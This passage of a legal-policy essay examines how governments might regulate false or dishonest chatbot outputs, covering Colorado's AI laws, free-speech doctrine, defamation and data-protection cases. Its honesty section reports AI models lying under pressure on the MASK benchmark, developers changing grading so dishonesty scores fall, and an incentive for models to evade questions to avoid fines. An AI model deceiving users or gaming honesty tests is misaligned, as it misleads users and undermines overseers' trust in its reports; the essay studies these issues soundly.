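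They differ most over Colorado. Cato considers the state's law itself a burden on speech because it prohibits certain outputs, but fears that the FTC would replace many censors with one. The ACLU defends laws like Colorado's, arguing that discrimination is conduct even if a chatbot's essay is protected speech. EPIC hardly discusses free speech. It argues that the FTC has no power to override state laws, and wants the agency to treat algorithmic discrimination as an unfair practice, as it did when it penalised the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers. ICLE is wary of using the unfairness power against inaccurate chatbot answers, because it thinks the First Amendment would defeat a claim that such answers are themselves an injury.

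They also disagree about what should happen instead. Cato would have the government teach people to judge AI answers, ICLE would rely on competition, and Public Knowledge and its partners favour factual disclosure about models. ICLE's example is Google, which quickly revised Gemini after the public mocked its historically absurd pictures. That worked because everyone could see the pictures, but competitors and customers would find it much harder to notice a slight slant in private answers about employment figures.

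### Why Colorado's law would probably not give way

Federal law overrides a state law when Congress says so, when it has taken over the whole subject, or when the two conflict. The FTC Act doesn't mention overriding state law, and states have long had their own consumer protection laws. The FTC therefore has to show a conflict, which its disclosure option makes hard to do. A company can obey both laws by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users it has done so. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes this impossible.

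Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might answer that such laws still obstruct the purpose of Section 5 because they push companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would want evidence of that from an actual case. It would also consider whether the document is a binding rule or a policy statement. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's Credit Practices Rule in the 1980s because the agency had carefully limited it to direct conflicts with state law. That rule was binding, but in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) the same court refused to let the FCC enforce the principles in a policy statement because no statute gave the agency that power.

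### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed its first AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024. It applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in fields such as education, employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

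The word "impact" caused most of the trouble. A rule can have a disparate impact if it applies the same terms to everyone but excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. For example, an employer who requires warehouse staff to be six feet tall will hire few women, even though the requirement doesn't mention them.

Two provisions of the 2024 act came closer to regulating opinion. The act generally exempted chatbots that answered questions, but only if their developer had a policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. It also did not count a company's use of AI to widen its applicant pool as discrimination if the aim was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A challenger could have argued that the state was rewarding companies that shared its views.

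The act never took effect. In May 2026, weeks before it was due to start on June 30, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The new law starts on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences a similar range of decisions and excludes systems not intended for such decisions. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses must notify the people affected. PYMNTS's *Colorado Pares Back AI Law as FTC Raises New Questions* reports that someone refused a job or a loan must receive an explanation of the technology's role and a chance for meaningful human review, and can correct personal data used in the decision.

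The FTC objects to the revised law because it still deals with liability. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the law divides liability between developer and business when someone sues over discrimination that state law already prohibits. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. The FTC fears that a developer could still be held liable for a customer's discrimination and would distort its model to avoid that risk.

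### Whether avoiding discrimination makes an output false

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants on how likely they are to stay for a year, and interviews everyone who scores above 70. It interviews 300 of the 600 men (50 percent) and 120 of the 400 women (30 percent). The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 80 percent as a sign of possible discrimination.

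The scores may be wrong. Perhaps the model learned from old records in which people with career gaps left early because the shifts made childcare difficult, and the employer has since changed the shifts. The model now underrates women who would stay, so removing the career gap from its calculation would make it both more accurate and less discriminatory. The National Consumer Law Center makes this general point in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Beaudet, in a comment published by the Digital Chamber, a trade group, cites research in *Nature* which found that a leading language model treated women as younger and less experienced when it wrote and judged résumés. The ACLU's example is a LinkedIn system that recommended men more often because they pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

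But if the scores are right, and the women in this pool really are more likely to leave, the FTC's argument is much stronger, and the claim that fairness always improves accuracy fails. Even so, disparate impact law doesn't require the employer to treat the probabilities as equal. The legal question is whether the job really needs this test and whether another would serve as well with less harm. The employer can leave every score unchanged and give it less weight, or look at skills instead. The employer may no longer be able to use the scores in the same way, even though they remain accurate.

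A developer might prefer to secretly add ten points to every woman's score. That would produce the false result the executive order describes, and the FTC could reasonably call it deceptive. But Colorado's law doesn't require it, and the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 already forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race. A court would probably treat the model's score as an employment test score.

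The ACLU's main authority for treating discrimination as conduct is *Pittsburgh Press* (1973). The Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and for women, because the columns helped employers discriminate illegally. The Court said the newspaper could still publish editorials defending the practice. The same distinction applies to AI. A chatbot's essay arguing that women make unreliable warehouse workers is protected if any AI output is, but a score that removes a particular woman from the list of candidates is part of a hiring decision. Under *Chiles*, courts should not treat something as conduct merely because a state calls it that, though that case involved only talk between a counsellor and a client.

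General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. A landlord might ask one whether tenants with housing vouchers miss more rent payments, then use the answer to reject an applicant. Under the 2024 act, a cautious developer had some reason to stop its model from answering, even if the model could give accurate figures. Cato's objection is strongest against this pressure, which would also keep the figures from a journalist. The revised law largely removes that reason, because a developer that never offered its chatbot for choosing tenants is not responsible for the landlord's decision.

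### Lawsuits and unfinished rules

xAI has sued over Colorado's law. According to Cato, it argues that it trained its model to seek "objective truth" and to state facts plainly whatever their political consequences. Cato discusses the suit as if it concerned SB 26-189, and blames that law's "disparate impact" standard for delays and litigation, but the description fits the 2024 act much better. Since the legislature replaced that act before it applied to anyone, a court has little reason left to rule on its duty of care. A challenge to the new law would need to show a credible threat from narrower provisions that have not started yet.

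Courts have begun to apply older discrimination law to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a man proceed with a disparate impact claim against the maker of a screening tool. Employers that used the tool had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The ACLU points out that the FTC itself has enforced the Fair Credit Reporting Act against companies whose tenant-screening software produced inaccurate reports, most recently RentGrow in July 2026. Both examples suggest that liability for automated decisions doesn't depend on a new theory of what models may output.

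The details of Colorado's disclosures are still open. The state attorney general was taking comments on rules until October 26, 2026, according to Forkast (2026). A notice telling an applicant that software helped to reject her states a plain fact about the decision, so *Zauderer* should cover it. If the rules also required developers to judge publicly how biased their own models are, *X Corp. v. Bonta* would give them a good argument against that requirement.

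| Question | The FTC's proposed statement | Colorado's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Is protected speech at stake? | Not if the case concerns a false advertisement. Probably yes if the FTC challenges how a developer trained its model (*Moody*). | Mostly no, because the law regulates decisions about people. The 2024 act's condition for exempting chatbots did affect speech. |
| Is falsity the reason for the restriction? | A specific false promise is a lawful target (*Alvarez*). An implied promise of the "best output" comes close to punishing inaccuracy itself. | No. The reason is unlawful discrimination, whether or not the output is true. |
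| Does it favour a viewpoint? | A serious risk, since both main examples concern left-wing aims (*R.A.V.*). Even-handed enforcement would reduce it. | Little sign of it in the 2026 law. The 2024 act's exception for diversity efforts gave challengers an argument. |
| Is it clear enough? | Clear for specific promises, but not for "accuracy", "bias" or "best output" (*FCC v. Fox*). | "Reasonable care" in the 2024 act left much open. The 2026 duties are more definite, but depend partly on unfinished rules. |
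| Does it stop speech in advance? | Not by itself (*Alexander*). An order dictating a model's answers might. Informal pressure is the likelier danger (*Bantam Books*). | No. Neither version requires official approval before release. |
| Does it force speech? | Yes, if a company must describe its own aims as opposed to accuracy (*Zauderer*, *NIFLA*). Publishing an existing system prompt would be easier to defend. | Yes, but the notices to applicants are mostly plain facts (*Zauderer*). A duty to assess one's own bias would be vulnerable (*X Corp.*). |

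## What the state may still do about honesty training and false outputs

The FTC's proposal would test whether a company has steered its model away from accuracy, so an official would eventually have to say what an accurate answer would have been. A rule about honesty seems to avoid that step, because it would compare a model's statement with what the model itself represents as true, not with an answer supplied by the government.

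Suppose a model with no special instructions says that 11.4 percent of Americans were poor in 2020. If a company's instructions lead the same model to tell a customer that the figure was below 5 percent, that answer is dishonest. A model that gave everyone the same wrong figure would be inaccurate but honest.

### How researchers measure honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into a test with 1,500 examples, 500 of which are withheld from the public. Each example concerns a checkable fact. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that suits an employer. The testers also ask about the fact three times in neutral prompts, without the pressure, and add two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers to these neutral questions agree, the testers treat them as the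 model's belief.

A second model judges which version of the fact each answer gives. The honesty score compares the answer given under pressure with the tested model's belief, without using the correct answer. The accuracy score compares that belief with the correct answer.

Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A government that tested only accuracy could therefore favour a less honest model.

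Those models are now old. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a ranking based on the withheld questions, lists scores from about 42 to 96 percent. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* is a researcher's preview of a test of seven newer models. It reports that most still fit the old pattern, but two are highly accurate and much more honest than the pattern predicts.

Developers can raise a model's honesty score without a list of approved facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting a Llama model's internal activity as it answered raised its score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a training method that records a model's answers to plain requests, then teaches the model to give the same answers under pressure.

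### Whether an honesty rule avoids the objections

Suppose a statute barred any chatbot that contradicts its own neutral answers in more than 5 percent of cases on a named test. A developer could run the test before release, so the rule would be far clearer than a duty to be "accurate". It would also treat a model that calls vaccines dangerous the same as one that calls them safe.

The free speech objection would remain, because the courts in *Alvarez* and *Shreya Singhal* struck down bans that covered deliberate lies. The rule would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only models that advise people about money or medicine, and if it let a model decline to answer.

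That last concession creates a loophole. The benchmark doesn't count evasion as lying, and Scale Labs reports that models evade the question or show no stable belief in roughly 25 to 35 percent of cases. A developer worried about a fine could make its model evade more often, and users would then get fewer true answers as well as fewer false ones.

Role play is harder to deal with. A user who asks for a villain's speech wants the model to say things it would otherwise contradict. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. The company then adopted MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count answers as dishonest when the model is obviously playing a role. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for its successor. The models changed along with the grading,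 so these figures can't show how much of the fall came from the new grading.

The change is defensible. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses an example from the MASK benchmark to argue that a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. It also shows that a prompt can sometimes change what a model represents as true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. But a company that picks the grading rule for its own product can turn a failing mark into a pass, and a statute would have to prevent that.

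Reading a model's internal state is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it is lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, about half of them given in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tried eight published detectors that look for signs of lying inside a model. Many missed the falsehoods, and every detector failed at least one further test. Some, for example, tracked whether the answer followed instructions rather than whether it was true. A new detector from the same team did better, but a court should want much more evidence before basing a penalty on such a detector.

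Automated judging also produces errors. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their judgments matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) attributes a few percentage points of its measured lie rates to mistakes by the judge. Errors of that size hardly matter for a model that lies in 40 percent of cases, but they matter a great deal for one that rarely lies. If a model lies 10 times in 1,000 and the judge mistakes 3 percent of the honest answers for lies, the test would record about 40 lies, and three quarters of them would be errors. A filter for rare false claims mostly blocks lawful answers for the same reason.

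Someone independent of both the developer and the government would have to run the test. In 2025 xAI set itself a limit of lying less than 50 percent of the time on MASK, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post by the blog AI Lab Watch. A week after publishing that limit, the company announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent, explaining that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. A government auditor would be stricter but could abuse its power to choose the questions. If most of them concerned the government's own record, developers would train hardest on that subject.

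An honesty rule also does nothing about propaganda in the training text. A model whose training text includes no casualty figures except the defence ministry's will repeat them whether or not it is pressured, so it will score perfectly on a test of honesty.

### Bodies that judge negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) anticipated a version of this problem. If training rewards a false statement and also penalises dishonesty, a model can satisfy both demands by coming to represent the falsehood as true. The paper therefore proposed judging statements by whether they are true.

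"Truthful AI" proposes a standard that covers only "negligent falsehoods", because perfect accuracy is impossible. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on the information the system had, what AI systems at the time can understand, and how much certainty the subject requires, but not on why the system made the statement. A model would not be negligent if it repeated an official jobs figure before the statistics office revised it, but it might be if it ignored the published revision.

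Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements. Either could be a government body, an industry body or a decentralised project like Wikipedia.

Evans and colleagues think AI should meet a higher standard than people do, partly because limiting machines leaves people free to speak. American law gives that argument less weight than they do, because *Lamont* protects readers even when the sender may have no rights. They also would not require proof of harm, which is expensive to establish, but harm is the element courts have most consistently required. Compulsory certification would amount to a licence to speak and would need the safeguards in *Freedman*. Voluntary private certification would raise few constitutional problems, since a developer could release its model without it.

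Evans and colleagues warn that their proposal is open to political capture. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, and their biased rulings could outlast them by serving as precedents or as training material for AI adjudicators. To reduce this risk, Evans and colleagues want rulings to depend on evidence rather than precedent, and would let a model state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. They also suggest having several bodies, but concede that this gives a political group more chances to capture one.

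Even an honest adjudicator could do damage. One example is a health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. The World Health Organization had publicly called that claim false in March, so an adjudicator that trusted the leading authority would have ruled against an answer that scientists now accept. The agency could still have given the answer with a caveat, but a law requiring the caveat would be compelled speech.

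### Defamation suits

Courts already judge individual false outputs in defamation suits. In May 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights group had filed. ChatGPT replied that the group was accusing Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial.

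Walters lost *Walters v. OpenAI* on every main element of his defamation claim. Riehl, the ChatGPT user, had not believed its answer about Walters, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and he established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a model it knew could make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for any error, however careful the developer had been. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

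The ruling binds no other court, and Walters had unusually weak facts. He would have had a much stronger claim if OpenAI had ignored his complaint and an employer had then believed the answer and turned him down for a job.

German law offers an easier remedy because it requires proof of fault for damages but not for an order to stop making a false statement. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating the claim that taxpayers' money funds Campact, a campaign group that relies on donations. The court attributed the statement to xAI because it had appeared on Grok's public account on X, which the company runs. Each violation could cost xAI up to €250,000. The order was provisional, and an American judge would rarely grant one at that stage. But a court rather than a ministry found the statement false, and the order covered only that statement.

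Private settlements can bring outcomes that no judge could order as a remedy for one false statement. Meta's chatbot had falsely linked Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled his defamation suit in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

### Correcting personal data

A European who finds a false statement about herself in a chatbot's answer can also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. She doesn't have to prove damage to her reputation.

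The privacy group noyb has filed data protection complaints against OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about real people. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, or block it without blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this with correct details about his children and home town. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model.

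In C-460/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how search engines should handle disputed facts. Two people in the investment business wanted Google to stop listing critical articles in searches for their names. The Court held that Google must remove a link if the person shows that a significant part of the article is manifestly inaccurate. The person must provide the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, but doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. Google doesn't have to investigate the claim itself, and if the evidence is unclear, it can keep the link until a regulator or a court decides.

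This procedure would suit chatbots fairly well. Holmen could use official records to prove that his sons are alive. A politician who disliked a summary of her voting record would have to go to a regulator or a court. The law protects only living individuals, so no ministry could use it to remove a claim about vaccines or job growth.

The remedy is harder to apply to a model than to a search engine, which can remove one link and leave the rest. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT had called him a convicted criminal. Such a block also suppresses true statements about him and about everyone who shares his name. A regulator should therefore first ask whether the developer can correct the particular error, for example by having the model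 check a reliable source.

### Consumer suits and advertised accuracy

American states can sue when a company misleads its customers about a chatbot. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to guide other plaintiffs and show legislators which problems they might address. Eight more states sued in October. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

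As with the FTC's theory, the states' cases will be strongest where a company promised a specific safeguard and didn't provide it. The terms of any settlement will matter as much as the complaint, because a company may accept restrictions on its model's answers that a legislature could not impose. A judge asked to approve such a settlement should ask whether each restriction corrects a proven deception.

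Claims about accuracy are easier to test when they contain a number. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53 percent accurate on ordinary text, and in August 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring Workado to have evidence for such claims. Pieces Technologies, which summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. In 2024 it settled with Texas, denying wrongdoing but agreeing to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

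Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that test results could support accuracy claims that developers already choose to make. They oppose requiring such tests for now because many don't measure what they are supposed to. The Grok figures show that advertisements would need careful wording. A company that called its model "99 percent honest" should have to say which version of the test it used and whether role play counted.

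### Public money for research and tests

A government can pay for better tests without telling any developer what its model must say. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains a free collection of tests that includes MASK, which allowed the researcher replicating that benchmark to work alone. A state could also pay a university to write new questions and keep them secret. The state could then publish the results for every model, since a government may speak for itself.

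Research money is open to political influence. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe protected speech, and cancelled many existing grants. Under *Rust*, the government has wide freedom to choose what it funds. Researchers who lose a grant may look for other money, but a developer subject to a truth mandate has no such alternative. Multi-year grants awarded by independent reviewers would give some protection against a change of government.

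### A checklist for drafters

A legislature that still wants to penalize false outputs should be able to point to the words in its draft that meet each of these requirements.

1. **Defined harm.** The rule names the injury, such as a lost job, a poisoning or a missed vote. In India the injury must also fall under a ground listed in Article 19(2).
2. **Provable falsehood.** The rule covers statements of fact that evidence can settle, and the accuser has to prove them false. It leaves out opinion, parody, fiction the user asked for and fair reports of what others have claimed.
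3. **Stated mental element.** The rule specifies what the developer must have known. Knowing that every model makes mistakes is not enough.
4. **Independent decision-maker.** A court or tribunal decides, and nobody rules on a claim about their own department.
5. **Notice and appeal.** The developer sees the exact output and the evidence against it, and can appeal. The authorities publish any order that affects users, so that users can challenge it too.
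6. **Remedy after publication.** Nobody needs approval before releasing a model. Any order to stop repeating a statement follows a judgment and covers only that statement.

The order in the left column below is invented, but it borrows its worst features from real rules.

| Defective clause | What is wrong with it | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model shall produce false or misleading information about medicines. | It requires no harm, and "misleading" has no limit. | A developer is liable to a user who suffers physical injury or financial loss by relying on its model's false statement of fact about a medicine's dose, ingredients or effects. |
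| The health ministry shall determine what is false. | The ministry would be judging criticism of its own advice. | A court decides, and the user must prove the statement false. The ministry may give evidence, but its opinion does not bind the court. |
| A developer is liable for every violation. | It punishes honest mistakes and encourages refusals. | The user must prove that the developer knew its model was making this statement and knew it was false, or recklessly ignored specific evidence of this when it had a practical way to correct the model. |
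| The developer shall comply with a ministry notice within three hours. | It leaves no time for a reply or a hearing. | A complaint must include the question, the answer and the evidence. The developer has 14 days to reply before the user may sue, and either side may appeal. |
| The model shall present the ministry's position as correct. | It compels speech. | *Deleted.* The ministry may publish its own evidence. |
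| The ministry may order a developer to retrain its model. | It restrains future answers that no court has examined. | The court may award damages and, after a final judgment, forbid the developer to let its model repeat the statement. It may not prescribe how the developer trains the model. |

The redraft would probably survive in Europe and has a reasonable chance in the United States. An American developer would cite *Winter*, in which the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia was not held liable. But nobody had shown that the publisher knew about the error, and the redraft requires knowledge or recklessness.

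An Indian legislature would have to narrow the redraft further to fit Article 19(2). It could limit the rule to statements that promote a product. In *Tata Press v. MTNL* (1995), India's Supreme Court extended free speech protection to advertising but let the state restrict deceptive advertisements.

The redraft also provides no remedy for many falsehoods. If a chatbot tells a parent that vaccines cause autism and she has her child vaccinated anyway, she has no claim. If she refuses and the child catches measles, she would have to prove that she relied on the chatbot rather than a relative or a website, and that the developer knew about the answer or recklessly ignored it. Most people who receive that answer could not meet those conditions.
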